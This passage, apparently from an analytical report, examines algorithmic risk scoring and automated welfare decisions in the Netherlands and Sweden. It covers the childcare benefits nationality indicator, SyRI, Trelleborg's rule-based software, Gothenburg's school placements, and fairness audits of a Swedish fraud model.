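The authority found all of this unnecessary and discriminatory. It judged the Ghanaian and Bulgarian searches most severely, because European human rights law requires "very weighty reasons" for distinguishing people by nationality and the office had none.

These findings concern what the office was allowed to do and are weaker evidence of how nationality affected its work in practice. A higher chance of being checked was enough to count as a disadvantage. The authority itself concluded that nationality had been of no real use in the searches that followed tips. It read the minutes of the meetings where staff chose their next steps and saw no sign that nationality had influenced those choices. But the minutes began only in March 2018, so they cannot show what happened in 2013 and 2014, when the office was stopping benefits for whole groups of parents.

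### Was it racial profiling?

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls the model's use of nationality racial profiling. It argues that the indicator reveals a belief that people of certain nationalities are more likely to commit fraud, and that the tax authorities saw a link between ethnicity and crime. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens did not reach the same conclusion, reasoning that nationality does not reliably reveal a person's ethnic origin. It also found insufficient evidence that the office had intended or could have foreseen a distinction by ethnicity.

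The authority's narrower conclusion about the model fits the documents better. The indicator treated Dutch citizens of every origin alike and did not distinguish between foreign nationalities. The minister of finance later explained that the office had included it because of what earlier checks had found, which is a different reason from the one Amnesty International infers. That reason does not make the indicator fair, since those checks may have concentrated on foreigners.

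The authority's conclusion is less convincing for the fraud investigations. In one email an employee proposed an overview of applications "by ethnicity", and the template for analysing groups once had a row for "culture". The Tax Administration explained that the employee had meant nationality, and the authority accepted this. The Tax Administration also said that staff had not in practice filled in the row, although it had found a few such entries in older case descriptions. Even so, it is hard to believe that officials who singled out all Ghanaians could not have foreseen that they would be distinguishing people by ethnic origin.

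### The fine of €2.75 million

On 25 November 2021 the authority fined the minister of finance, who was legally responsible for the office's data. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) divides the total as follows:

| Use of nationality | Period covered by the fine | Finding | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing Dutch citizens' second nationality | January 2016 to June 2020 | Unlawful | €750,000 |
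| Indicator in the model | March 2016 to October 2018 | Unlawful and discriminatory | €1,000,000 |
| Fraud investigations | January 2016 to February 2019 | Unlawful and discriminatory | €1,000,000 |

The periods start no earlier than 2016 because the authority had no power to fine earlier violations of this kind. Its normal maximum fine for such violations was €750,000, but it applied a higher fine category to the two discriminatory uses.

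The authority set the fines so high partly because the Tax Administration had misled it. In July 2017 the director-general stated that the benefits office held no data on the dual nationality of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select them for extra checks. The office's director corrected this only in April 2019, after the authority had learned from documents sent to the National Ombudsman that the dual nationalities were still in the system.

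The authority estimated that the violations had affected hundreds of thousands of people and possibly more than a million. This estimate includes people whose second nationality was merely stored in a database, so it is a poor guide to how many lost money. The minister accepted the findings, which makes them more credible, but the authority therefore did not have to answer an opponent's objections to its reasoning on discrimination.

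### The fraud list

The Tax Administration also kept a list of suspected fraudsters called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV). At the time, it both collected taxes and paid benefits (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021), so the list covered much more than childcare benefits.

Officials added people to the list based on their own suspicions, outside tips and requests for information from other public bodies. A person could therefore be listed because another authority had asked about them, even if no one had established fraud. More than 270,000 people were on the list before the Tax Administration switched it off in February 2020. They generally did not know they were on it, so they could not ask for a correction. A listing could also count against someone who needed a payment plan.

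In April 2022 the authority issued a fine of €3.7 million, its highest until then. The largest part, €1 million, was for running the FSV without a legal basis. The rest was for the lack of a defined purpose, incorrect and outdated entries, keeping data too long, poor security and involving the Tax Administration's own privacy officer too late. The FSV was a register that people filled in, not the risk classification model, and it did harm without any learning software.

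### The ruling against SyRI

The best-known Dutch court ruling on risk selection concerned another system, *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or SyRI. Legislation from 2014 allowed municipalities and national agencies to ask the ministry of social affairs to link their data on an area's residents, such as work, benefits, taxes, debts and housing. A risk model then flagged people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. Civil rights organisations and a trade union took the state to court.

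On 5 February 2020 the Hague District Court ruled that the legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The judges accepted that the state may use new technology to fight fraud. But Article 8 requires a fair balance between an interference with private life and its purpose, and they found the legislation "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" to show that it struck one.

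The state had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people would adapt their behaviour if it did. Neither the court nor the people flagged could therefore check how the model arrived at a result, and the state had no duty to tell people they had been flagged. The judges were also concerned about discrimination, because the authorities had used SyRI only in "problem neighbourhoods". Without seeing the model, nobody could tell whether the safeguards dealt with that risk. The state did not appeal.

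The court struck down the SyRI legislation because the state could not show that the system was fair, so the state bore the consequences of keeping it secret. The ruling did not establish that SyRI had treated anyone wrongly. It also left open whether SyRI took automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22. The right to private life therefore became a useful alternative to Article 22 for people challenging a system that only selects whom to investigate.

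### How much harm the model caused

None of the investigations by the data protection authority, parliament or Amnesty International gives the share of affected parents whom the model had selected. Of the three, Amnesty International emphasizes the model most, while the 2020 parliamentary committee stressed the recovery law and the teams that stopped benefits by hand. The accounts differ partly because of what each investigator chose or was allowed to study. Amnesty International calls the model a "small but important" aspect of the scandal and does not attribute all the harm to discrimination. It relied on the authority's report and government papers to explain how the model worked, so it is not an independent source on that point. The authority found that a high score could delay a new payment, but Amnesty International writes that selection immediately suspended benefits.

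If the monthly figure of 100 applications held from the start of 2013 to the end of 2019, the model sent at most 8,400 applications to officials. By mid-2021, some 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims. Even if every selected application had come from a different parent who was later harmed, the model would account for about a fifth of them. The true share could be much lower, since officials presumably approved some of the applications and may have checked some parents more than once. But the figure of 100 comes from one employee's statement, nobody has published monthly totals, and not everyone who came forward was necessarily a victim. The model therefore probably did not select most of the affected parents, but these figures are too uncertain to establish how many it did select.

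The Tax Administration also said that the model did not select cases for its fraud team, CAF. But the team sometimes checked whether many of the parents connected with a tip had high scores. A model that scored non-Dutch applicants higher could therefore make a tip about an agency with many foreign customers look more serious. How often this changed a decision is unknown.

Officials applied the same recovery rule to every parent they checked, so the model probably affected who was checked much more than what happened to them afterwards. The discrimination still wronged foreign parents who were checked partly for being foreign, even if the checks were otherwise correct.

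The nationality indicator cannot fully explain who was harmed. Amnesty International reports that the scandal disproportionately hit people with an immigrant background and people on low incomes. Many people with an immigrant background are Dutch citizens, and the indicator did not raise their scores. Other indicators may have raised their scores indirectly if those indicators were associated with origin or income, but the authority did not test for this.

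## What records requests and court cases revealed about Trelleborg's automated benefits

Trelleborg's rule-based software for social assistance is much simpler than the Dutch risk model, so the municipality should have been able to explain how it reaches a decision. Simon Vinge, chief economist at Akademikerförbundet SSR, a union that organises social workers, asked for an explanation. He received some screenshots and a flow chart after complaining to the Parliamentary Ombudsmen. The radio journalist Freddi Ramel asked for the source code and received it after winning in court.

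### How a monthly application reached a decision

Trelleborg, which has a little over 40,000 residents, put its applications online before it automated its decisions. In 2015 it became the first municipality in Sweden to let people apply for social assistance over the internet. A year later, three-quarters of applications were made online, and every applicant had a decision within one working day, compared with ten days before. These figures come from the municipality's own account, published by the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation. If they are right, most of the reduction in waiting time came before software began making decisions in 2017.

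The best description of the system is *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden’s cities embrace automation of welfare*, a 2020 article by AlgorithmWatch, a research organisation that studies automated decisions. First-time applicants met a caseworker, and recipients then had to reapply every month. If they reapplied online, they entered their income and expenses, and the software compared these with the previous month's figures. It also fetched tax records, income statements and student loan information from a database that combines information from seven agencies. If little had changed, the software approved or rejected the application according to its rules, and the decision could be ready in less than a minute. If the applicant's situation had changed significantly, the software passed the application to a caseworker.

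For example, if a man reports no income and the same rent in April as in March, and the registers show no wages, the software can decide his application. If the registers show a new wage, a caseworker will probably have to look at the application.

The software handled about one in three reapplications. Caseworkers handled the rest and all first applications, so only a minority of the municipality's decisions could be called "fully automated".

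Schlyter, who represented Trelleborg, told AlgorithmWatch that every recipient still got an individual assessment, because a caseworker had met each of them at the start and people checked any new circumstances. Swedish law has traditionally required such an assessment for social assistance. But Schlyter's claim holds only if the software detects every change that matters. A recipient's income and rent can stay the same while a child falls ill or a relationship turns violent. Unless the form asked about such changes, the software could not detect them.

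Svensson (2019), in *Tekniken är den enkla biten* ("Technology is the easy part"), examined how Swedish municipalities automate these decisions. Vinge's union paid for part of the study after members became concerned about Trelleborg, but Svensson's view of social workers is less flattering than that might suggest. Svensson said decisions on assistance had been moving from individual judgement towards general rules for 20 years, so the software continued a change that caseworkers had already been part of. Municipalities told Svensson that they had built their software to follow the steps social workers took, so it would repeat any prejudices or bad habits in those steps.

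### The request for an explanation

Vinge, who later co-edited *Algorithmic Rule*, asked Trelleborg in June 2018 how the software made decisions. He had a stake in the issue, because his union represents people whose work the software takes over. He talked to officials, watched a short film about the automation and then asked for screenshots of the program. After nearly a year without an answer, he complained to Sweden's parliamentary ombudsmen, who supervise public bodies.

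AlgorithmWatch dates the complaint to September 2019, which fits the long wait. The 2018 date given elsewhere seems to be that of the original request.

Vinge then received the screenshots and the flow chart. He argued that they fell short of the "meaningful information" that Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to receive about the logic behind solely automated decisions that concern them. In 2020 he still did not know which parameters led to a refusal. Trelleborg maintained that it had supplied everything he had asked for.

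The law gave Vinge less support than he suggested. Article 15 protects the person whose data an organisation processes, but Vinge was asking on behalf of the public. The principle of public access gives the public rights, but it covers only existing documents, so an authority does not have to write a new one in plain language. An applicant could have relied on Article 15, but Trelleborg's staff said in 2018 that applicants often did not realise that software processed their applications. By 2020, the municipality's web page for applicants mentioned robotic process automation.

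The ombudsmen had no power to order Trelleborg to explain its software, and by autumn 2020, a year after the complaint, Vinge had heard nothing from them. No decision appears in accounts of the dispute from 2020 and 2021, so it remained unclear how much a municipality must explain to someone who asks.

### The court ruling on the source code

Ramel first approached Trelleborg and the Danish company that had written the software, and the company sent him back to the municipality. In autumn 2019 he formally requested the source code under the principle of public access. Trelleborg refused, saying the code was not an official document. When Ramel appealed, the municipality argued the code was a trade secret.

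On 21 February 2020 an administrative court of appeal ruled for Ramel. The judges reasoned that the company had developed the software for Trelleborg's specific needs and that Trelleborg now owned it, so it was not a licensed product that a company still controlled for commercial purposes. They also concluded that giving Ramel the code would not harm any individuals.

The ruling was a clear victory for Ramel, but its reasoning may not help other journalists who request source code. Public bodies often license software that the supplier still owns and sells to others. A trade-secret claim would be stronger in such a case, and the court did not decide that such a claim should be rejected.

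The data journalism firm J++ (*Algorithm investigations*, 2020) analysed the code for AlgorithmWatch and the Swedish weekly *Dagens Samhälle*. The code consisted of 136,000 lines of rules in 127 files of XML, a text format for structured data. Some files seemed to contain old rules that the software no longer used. With a lot of work, J++ could outline a general decision tree, but it could not be certain what the rules did.

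Suppose, for example, that a line of code tells the software to stop an application if field 17 exceeds field 12 by more than the value in field 40. A reader can follow the logic without knowing whether the rule concerns rent or income, how large a difference it allows, or whether it stops every second application or one in a thousand. To find out, the reader needs the data that the software used, which the journalists did not have. The code also exchanged information with other programs, which made it even harder to follow.

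To check Trelleborg's rules by reading them, someone therefore needed the data and a guide to what each field meant, as well as knowledge of the law.

Vinge told AlgorithmWatch that having the code did not change anything, and in their book, Vinge and Fjaestad argue that open code is not enough to give citizens influence. This seems right for most applicants, who could do nothing with 127 files. But they undervalue the code's use to specialists, who can ask precise questions from even an incomplete decision tree. Trelleborg could have made the code far more useful by also publishing the grounds for refusal and a set of invented applications with the software's decision on each.

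The files also contained the names and social security numbers of about 250 people, apparently residents who had been in contact with the municipality about welfare. Some of the information concerned home care for elderly people. The information seems to have been in the code since 2017. Subcontractors could see it, and after the ruling so could anyone who requested the code. When *Dagens Samhälle* asked for a copy, Trelleborg got the files from the Danish company and passed them on without screening them. The municipality then began an investigation, and J++ lists an article about it reporting the leak.

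The leak is a weak argument for keeping such code secret, because the personal details should not have been in the program files and might still be there without Ramel's request. Trelleborg had fought in court to protect the code as a trade secret, apparently without noticing that it contained details identifying residents.

### Whether a municipality could let software decide

Trelleborg's legal authority to automate these decisions was also doubtful. Under the Local Government Act, a municipal committee holds the power to decide and can delegate it to an employee. Trelleborg and its lawyers thought a committee could also delegate it to software, but according to AlgorithmWatch, nobody else agreed. The 2018 clause that let state agencies automate their decisions did not cover municipalities.

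Trelleborg also argued that its software only supported decisions made by people. Its project leader said in 2018 that every case had a formally accountable civil servant. An official also judged whether the applicant was available for work, which the project leader considered the main issue in social assistance.

This is hard to reconcile with the monthly routine, in which the software went through an application and produced a yes or a no, or with the municipality's publicity, which had introduced the software as a digital co-worker called Ernst. Having a named official may help an applicant who wants to complain, but an official who has not looked at a decision cannot easily explain it.

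Trelleborg became a model for other municipalities despite the legal doubts. Sweden's innovation agency, Vinnova, and the Swedish Association of Local Authorities and Regions helped 14 municipalities to develop their own versions by March 2018, according to OECD OPSI. In a survey that the association published in November 2019, 8% of municipalities used some form of automation, but only Trelleborg used it to make decisions. In the same survey, 40% planned to automate administrative work in the coming years.

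In Kungsbacka, a town some 300 kilometres to the north, 12 of the 16 social workers left when the municipality introduced the Trelleborg model in 2018, and most did not return. Inger Grahn, the local representative of Vinge's union, said the social workers thought the automated part might be illegal. They also objected to moving social assistance from the social services department to the department of work. Caseworkers there would concentrate on getting people into jobs and could miss other problems, such as a child's welfare.

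The resignations show how strongly the staff opposed the model as a whole, but they are poor evidence about automated decisions because Kungsbacka had not introduced full automation by early 2020.

The government ordered an investigation of municipal automation in January 2020. In July 2022, five years after Trelleborg had started, an amendment allowed municipalities to automate decisions, according to a chapter by Charlotta Kronblad, a digitalisation researcher at the University of Gothenburg, in Vinge and Fjaestad's book. The amendment suggests that the critics had read the old law correctly, although parliaments sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt. Even in that case, Trelleborg had automated its decisions while the law was unclear.

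Municipalities still may not automate everything. Sundsvalls kommun's checklist, *Checklista för bedömning av automatiserat beslutsfattande*, lists decisions that a committee cannot delegate to software, including procurement and decisions that people challenge through a legality review, in which a court can annul a municipal decision but not replace it. Social assistance decisions are not among them, because applicants have an ordinary right of appeal. Purely mechanical decisions, such as charging a fee from a fixed tariff, need no delegation. That exception would hardly have helped Trelleborg before 2022, since deciding on social assistance calls for judgement.

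### The burden of proof in Gothenburg

Kronblad, a former lawyer, knows the subject partly from a lawsuit over school places. In spring 2020, Gothenburg used an algorithm to allocate places for the first time, and it gave Kronblad's son a school the family had not chosen. Under Swedish law, children should get the school their parents choose unless this would prevent another child from getting a place nearby. If a city considers distance, it should use the walking or cycling route. Gothenburg's program measured in a straight line, although a large river divides the city, and gave too little weight to parents' choices. Some children did not get a place at a school they could see from their kitchen window.

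Each mistake led to others, because a child the program sent across the river took a place from a local child, who then had to go elsewhere.

Stockholm School of Economics' *AI and Algorithms in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022) reports 12,000 placements, with more than 1,000 children in the wrong schools. In a 2025 article for FEPS, a Brussels think tank, Kronblad wrote that about 700 children had to complete their lower secondary education in the wrong school. The two figures are compatible, because the city had offered to move 450 children who lived more than eight kilometres from their new schools. But both come from Kronblad's research, and any such count depends on which of the many possible lawful allocations is used for comparison.

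In May 2020 Kronblad asked the administrative court to review the legality of the code instead of appealing one child's placement. If the court had found the code unlawful, the city would have had to allocate all the places again. Kronblad argued that software had made the decisions, which the law did not yet permit in municipalities, and that the software's rules conflicted with school law. According to the FEPS article, Kronblad had sent the city about 20 emails asking for the algorithm and never got it. The lawsuit therefore relied on a list of actual placements, from which Kronblad inferred how the program must have worked. The city answered that the system had only supported human decisions, but submitted no evidence for this.

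The court dismissed the case. It ruled that Kronblad had to disprove the city's claims and prove that the placements "were made by computer software and not by municipal delegates". The code could have helped show what happened, but only the city could produce it, and the court did not ask for it.

The administrative court of appeal refused to hear the case, and Kronblad turned to the Supreme Administrative Court. In March 2021, while that court was considering the request, the city's auditors published a report that confirmed much of Kronblad's argument. The school authority had ignored warnings from headteachers and the software's developers about the straight-line distances. It had made only a few spot checks before sending out the placements, partly because it feared that administrators might be tempted to change individual decisions. The person who had formally taken the decisions had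 not seen them. Kronblad submitted the report as new evidence, but the Supreme Administrative Court declined to take the case and gave no reasons.

People who call a decision unlawful should normally have to prove their facts, because otherwise anyone could put an authority to great trouble over a mere suspicion. But Kronblad had gone well beyond suspicion, and the city could easily have settled the matter by opening its system to the court. Kronblad points out that Swedish courts have a duty to investigate and sometimes shift the burden of proof when only one side has access to the evidence. The chapter also cites a 2024 ruling by the Supreme Administrative Court as an example of a municipality having to account for the information behind a contested decision.

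Ramel's success depended heavily on getting a clear refusal from Trelleborg, which he could appeal. Gothenburg neither gave Kronblad the algorithm nor formally rejected the request, so there was no decision to appeal. A municipality that doesn't answer can therefore be harder to challenge than one that refuses. The usual remedy is a complaint to the ombudsmen, which had already proved slow for Vinge.

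The code alone might not have been enough. Kronblad told the Supreme Administrative Court that people would also need the information a city enters into such a system, and the journalists who worked on Trelleborg's code ran into the same problem.

Whether a municipality can now automate a particular school placement seems to depend on which kind of appeal applies to it. According to Kronblad, municipalities are now allowed to let software make the final decision on school placements, but this may be too simple. Kronblad's own case was a legality review, and the list from Sundsvalls kommun excludes decisions that people challenge in that way.

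### Whether applicants in Trelleborg lost out

No investigation has found a large group of social assistance applicants in Trelleborg whom the software wrongly refused or underpaid. The best-documented harm to residents is the exposure of about 250 people's details. As far as the evidence shows, Trelleborg failed by automating decisions without a clear legal basis and by not explaining them in a way the public could understand.

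This is only weak evidence that the software made few mistakes. Gothenburg's errors came to light because thousands of parents received their decisions on the same afternoon, could compare them, and could see from a map that something was wrong. People on social assistance can't compare decisions as easily, because each one depends on private details of income and expenses. The municipality said that its payments fell after it introduced the software and moved staff to other work. More people may have found jobs, the software may have refused people who were entitled to help, or both. Caseworkers could find out by rechecking a random sample of the automated decisions, but nobody appears to have published such a check.

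## What statistical audits of risk-scoring models measured

Nobody appears to have rechecked a random sample of Trelleborg's automated decisions, but the Swedish Social Insurance Agency did investigate a random sample of applicants scored by one of its models. The model scored applications for temporary parental allowance, which parents receive when they stay home with a sick child. In 2017 the agency investigated some parents because of their scores and others at random. Auditors can use the results from both groups to estimate how often the model flagged people who had made no mistake, and whether it did so more often for some groups than others.

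### How journalists obtained the results

Lighthouse Reports, working with the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, sent the agency its first request in October 2021. According to Lighthouse Reports (2024), the agency rejected it immediately, then rejected nearly all of the dozens of requests it received over the next three years. It would not confirm how many people its models had flagged, or whether it had trained the models on random samples. The journalists went to court twice. In an email thread that still included one of the reporters, apparently by oversight, a senior official hoped that the agency was "done with" that reporter.

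An administrative court of appeal had upheld the agency's argument that disclosure would help fraudsters, according to a spokesperson quoted in Computer Weekly's *Swedish authorities urged to discontinue AI welfare system*. The argument is reasonable for the code and the list of characteristics the model uses, because applicants who knew them could adjust their applications to get a lower score. It is much weaker for figures on how the model treats women or people born abroad, because applicants cannot change their sex or birthplace to avoid a check. The agency declined to explain how such figures would help fraudsters.

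The agency had refused to hand over the dataset, but the journalists eventually got it from the Inspectorate for Social Security (ISF), which supervises the agency. The ISF had collected the results of the 2017 investigations for its critical 2018 report, and it released the data when the journalists asked for it.

Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes a dataset of 1,047 randomly selected people and 5,082 people picked by the model, which records whether investigators found a mistake in each person's application. The ISF supplied five versions, each giving one characteristic of the person: sex, income, education, whether they were born abroad, or whether they have a foreign background (they or both their parents were born abroad). Nobody can link the versions, so the data can't show, for example, how the model treated women with a foreign background.

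### Selection rates, false positives and precision

Three measures matter most here, and each uses a different group of people as its base:

- The selection rate is the share of all applicants in a group whom the model picks for investigation.
- The false positive rate is the share of people without a mistake whom the model picks anyway.
- Precision is the share of the people picked who turn out to have made a mistake.

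An agency that wants to use its investigators well will look mainly at precision, since low precision means investigators spend much of their time checking correct applications. A parent who has made no mistake has more reason to care about the false positive rate.

To calculate the first two, the journalists estimated the number of applicants in each group from the random sample. Men made up 43.94% of the sample, so the journalists assumed that men also made up 43.94% of the 977,730 applicants in 2017, or about 430,000. They estimated the number of mistakes in each group in the same way. Lighthouse Reports describes the 977,730 both as applicants and as applications. The difference affects the size of each rate but not the comparison between groups, because the total cancels out.

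The results were as follows, with each number showing how many times higher the figure was for the first group than for the second:

| Groups compared | Selection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign and Swedish background | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| Without and with a university degree | 3.3 | over 3 | 1.19 |
| Below and above median income | 2.97 | over 3 | 1.09 |

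The model selected a small share of parents, about six in every 1,000 women and four in every 1,000 men. Selection put those parents at a disadvantage, although the agency claimed it did not. The agency processes about three-quarters of cases for this benefit automatically, but a parent with a very high score faced an investigator who could search social media accounts, obtain data from banks and schools, and interview neighbours. The investigation could also delay payments.

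The journalists resampled the data 10,000 times to check whether chance could explain the differences, and concluded that it could not. Eight academic experts supported the work. On the day the investigation appeared, Amnesty International (2024) called for the agency to stop using such systems. Amnesty had also reviewed the analysis and suggested improvements, so its statement is not independent confirmation of the findings. However, the agency could have disputed the figures, and it did not challenge the findings or the design.

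The last column of the table could still help the agency's case, because the model's flags were correct more often for people with a foreign background, low earners and people without a degree than for others. By that measure, the model did not flag these three groups too often.

### Why equal precision can produce unequal false positives

A model can be equally precise for two groups and still wrongly flag the innocent members of one group far more often. This happens when one group makes more mistakes. Take two invented groups of 10,000 applicants, A and B, with error rates of 20% and 10%:

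| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a mistake | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Applicants without a mistake | 8,000 | 9,000 |
| Flagged by the model | 400 | 200 |
| Flagged correctly | 200 | 100 |
| Flagged wrongly | 200 | 100 |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 1.1% |

Twice as many people in group A as in group B have made mistakes, and the model flags twice as many people in group A. In both groups, half of the people flagged have made a mistake. But someone who has made no mistake is more than twice as likely to be investigated in group A as in group B.

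The agency could not remove this difference without creating another. To raise group B's false positive rate to 2.5% while keeping precision at 50%, the model would have to flag 450 people in group B. That is more than it flags in group A, although people in group B make half as many mistakes.

This conflict became well known in 2016 through COMPAS, a program that American courts used to assess defendants. The news organization ProPublica showed that COMPAS wrongly labeled black defendants as future criminals more often than white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, rejected ProPublica's measure of bias. Researchers have since listed dozens of definitions of fairness, some of which cannot be satisfied together, so an agency can nearly always find a measure by which its model looks fair.

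This defence does not work for the Swedish model's treatment of women, because women in the random sample made no more mistakes than men. Suppose that 10,000 women and 10,000 men both have an error rate of 20%. Suppose the model flags 300 women, 50% of them correctly, and 200 men, 54% of them correctly, which is roughly the gap in precision that the journalists found. It then wrongly flags 150 of the 8,000 women who made no mistake (1.9%) and 92 of the 8,000 men who made none (1.2%). A woman without a mistake is therefore about 1.6 times as likely to be flagged as a man without one, close to the real figure of 1.7. The model also catches 150 of the women's 2,000 mistakes but only 108 of the men's 2,000, so men who make mistakes escape more often, as the journalists also found in the real data.

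The women whom the model flagged had made mistakes slightly less often than the men it flagged. The difference is small, but it is evidence against one explanation the agency might give for why the model flagged more women. The agency might say that it looks only for the riskiest half a percent of applicants, and that more women could belong to this group even if women and men make equally many mistakes on average. If that were the reason, one would expect the flagged women to have made mistakes at least as often as the flagged men.

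The evidence for the other groups is less clear. The published ratios for low earners are consistent with each other only if low earners made more mistakes than high earners, so part of the gap in selection reflects a real difference in mistakes. Comparing a group's share of all mistakes with its share of the people flagged can allow for this. Women were 56% of the random sample and so made about 56% of the mistakes at most, but they were about 66% of the people the model flagged. Lighthouse Reports found that people with a foreign background, low earners and people without a degree were also overrepresented by this measure. The ISF had used a similar test in 2018.

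This test answers the agency better than raw selection rates do, but it is also open to objection. A model designed to find the most likely mistakes will not select people in proportion to all mistakes. If one group contains many applicants with a very high risk, that group will be overrepresented even when the model applies the same standard to everyone. The higher precision for people with a foreign background is consistent with this, but also with investigators having looked harder for mistakes in that group, since the data include only the mistakes they found. The evidence of unfair selection is therefore stronger for women than for people with a foreign background, even though the difference in selection rates is larger for the second group.

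### What one year of results leaves open

The finding that women made no more mistakes than men comes from a sample of only about 590 women and 460 men. If the overall error rate was a fifth, as in a later and larger sample, the true rates for women and men could still differ by about five percentage points. But even if the rates were 22.5% for women and 17.5% for men, women would have been 1.3 times as likely to make a mistake, which would not account for a selection rate 1.5 times as high.

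The age of the data is a more serious problem, because the results cover only one of the years in which the agency used the model. The agency may have retrained it after 2017 and made it fairer or less fair. The journalists asked for the same figures for later years, but the agency refused. If the model had improved, the agency could have shown this in a small table without revealing how the model worked.

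The results also don't show why the model selected more women. It might have used sex directly or used something associated with sex, such as working hours. It might also have learned from old investigations in which officials had concentrated on certain parents. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Removing sex from the model would correct only the first, and the last would require new training data from randomly selected cases. Without the code, the list of characteristics and the training data, an outsider can't tell which explanation is right.

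In the Netherlands, journalists had the kind of evidence that was missing in Sweden. Lighthouse Reports (2023) and the magazine WIRED examined the model that Rotterdam had used to score welfare recipients. They built an interface for the city's algorithm to show how it calculated a score. With a working model, a researcher can change one characteristic of an invented person, such as age or sex, and see how much the score changes. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, told the journalists that the system was essentially "random guessing". The newsroom lacked the results of the city's investigations, so it could examine how the model calculated scores but not how many people the city had wrongly investigated.

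A third kind of Dutch evidence concerns the national student-grant agency, DUO, which used a risk-profiling system from 2012 to 2023 to choose which students to check for abuse of the grant for those living away from home. Amnesty International concluded in *Profiled without protection* that the system had discriminated by race and by economic and social situation. That conclusion does not require a false positive rate, because a profile can discriminate by sending investigators to one group more often without good reason. The finding therefore doesn't show how many students the agency checked in error.

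Amsterdam piloted a model called Smart Check and then abandoned it. A pilot is a good time to measure false positives, because a city can investigate a random sample alongside the flagged cases before it relies on the model for everyone. The Swedish agency also had a random sample, and in 2018 the ISF used it to show that something was wrong, but the agency kept the model for seven more years.

### The agency's own test for equal treatment

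After the ISF's report, the Swedish agency designed a procedure to check whether its models treated groups equally. The journalists obtained a document that describes it. The procedure has three steps:

1. The agency compares a group's share of the random sample with its share of the people the model picked. The group fails if its share has doubled, halved or changed by more than 30 percentage points. If the group passes, the agency stops there.
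2. If the group fails, the agency compares its share of the people picked with its share of those picked correctly. A difference of more than 10 percentage points counts as a second failure.
3. If the group fails again, a unit in the legal department decides whether the agency may use the model anyway.

The agency confirmed that it used the procedure but would not release any results, so the journalists applied the first two steps to the 2017 data. Only the group with higher education failed the first step, because its share had halved, and every group passed the second. The procedure would therefore have cleared a model that, according to the ISF, did not meet the standard of equal treatment.

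The first step is permissive. Women were 56% of the random sample, so a tolerance of 30 points would by itself let their share rise to 86%, or about six women for every man. The rule against halving is stricter, because it is breached once men's share falls from 44% to 22%. At that point the model selects about 3.6 women for every man, which Lighthouse Reports rounds to "nearly four times as many". More women than men apply, so a woman could be almost 2.8 times as likely as a man to be investigated before the procedure registered a problem. For two groups of equal size, the limit is three times.

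Some tolerance is necessary because shares in a random sample vary by chance. But in a sample of 1,047 people, chance will rarely move the share of women by more than about three percentage points. Sample size cannot explain a tolerance ten times as large.

The second step is supposed to check whether a large difference in selection is justified, but it is also easy to pass because it allows a gap of up to 10 percentage points between a group's share of the people picked and its share of the correct picks. If a model picks equal numbers of men and women, it passes even when 60% of the correct picks are men, which would make it one and a half times as precise for men as for women. Small groups have even less protection. If a minority makes up 9% of the people picked, the model would pass even if every member of that minority it picked were innocent.

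Women passed the first step, so they would not have reached the second. The agency also does not test combinations of characteristics, so it could miss a model that treats immigrant women much worse than either immigrants or women in general. Lighthouse Reports calls the procedure self-serving. The thresholds favour the agency, but the document does not give officials' reasons for choosing them, and officials may not have worked out what the thresholds would allow.

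### A fraud estimate that depends on two days

The agency defended both the model and the secrecy by pointing to widespread fraud. The minister for social insurance, Anna Tenje, made a similar argument in February 2025 in a written answer to an MP in parliament. In that answer, *Försäkringskassans användning av AI* (Socialdepartementet, 2025), she put wrong payments across the whole welfare system at 15 to 20 billion kronor a year and wrote that half were suspected to be intentional.

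Försäkringskassan's memo *Felaktiga utbetalningar av tillfällig föräldrapenning* (2023) explains how the agency estimated wrong payments of temporary parental allowance in 2021. Officials took 8,320 randomly selected applications and asked employers and preschools whether the parent had been off work and the child at home. They found mistakes in 1,678 applications, or 20.2%. About 13% of the days claimed were wrong. The agency applied this percentage to the 9.25 million days it paid for that year, at an average of 1,076 kronor a day, and estimated that it had wrongly paid 1.3 billion kronor.

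This part of the estimate is fairly reliable because it comes from a large random sample. The agency noted that its margin of error of about 50 million kronor might be too narrow, since several wrong days often belong to the same application.

The estimate of fraud has a much weaker basis. The officials who checked the sample did not investigate whether parents had made their mistakes on purpose. The agency simply classified a mistake as intentional if it covered at least two full days. This decision has a large effect on the result:

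| Wrong days needed to count as intentional | Applications | Share of all applications with mistakes | Estimated sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more | 414 | 25% | 755 million kronor |
| Four or more | 103 | 6% | about 330 million kronor |

The agency published the first row. The sum in the second row assumes that the wrong days in these 103 applications, a quarter of the total, cost the average amount. Neither threshold measures intent. Under the two-day rule, a parent who confuses the dates of a long illness may count as a fraudster, while one who knowingly claims benefit for a single day at work does not. The true amount of fraud could therefore be lower or higher than the agency's estimate.

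An earlier government commission had classified 71% of the money wrongly paid in 2017 as suspected fraud. The agency's figure for 2021 was 57%, but the agency used a different method, so the drop is not evidence that parents committed less fraud.

Försäkringskassan described its clearly stated definition as a strength compared with its previous estimate, which is fair because readers can see what the number depends on. When the journalists asked why it had chosen two days, the agency refused to answer, saying the information would help people commit fraud. It had already published the threshold, so it is hard to see how explaining the choice would have helped them.

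Court records provide another indication, though not a decisive one. In 2022 the agency investigated 5,520 cases of suspected fraud with this benefit and referred 1,686 of them to the police. The following year prosecutors reported the outcome of 1,054 cases, of which about a quarter ended in a conviction (166) or a plea bargain (83). Proving intent in court is difficult, and some of the other parents may well have cheated. Even so, the figures give little support to the assumption that a mistake of two days normally means fraud.

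### From the first warnings to the closed inspection

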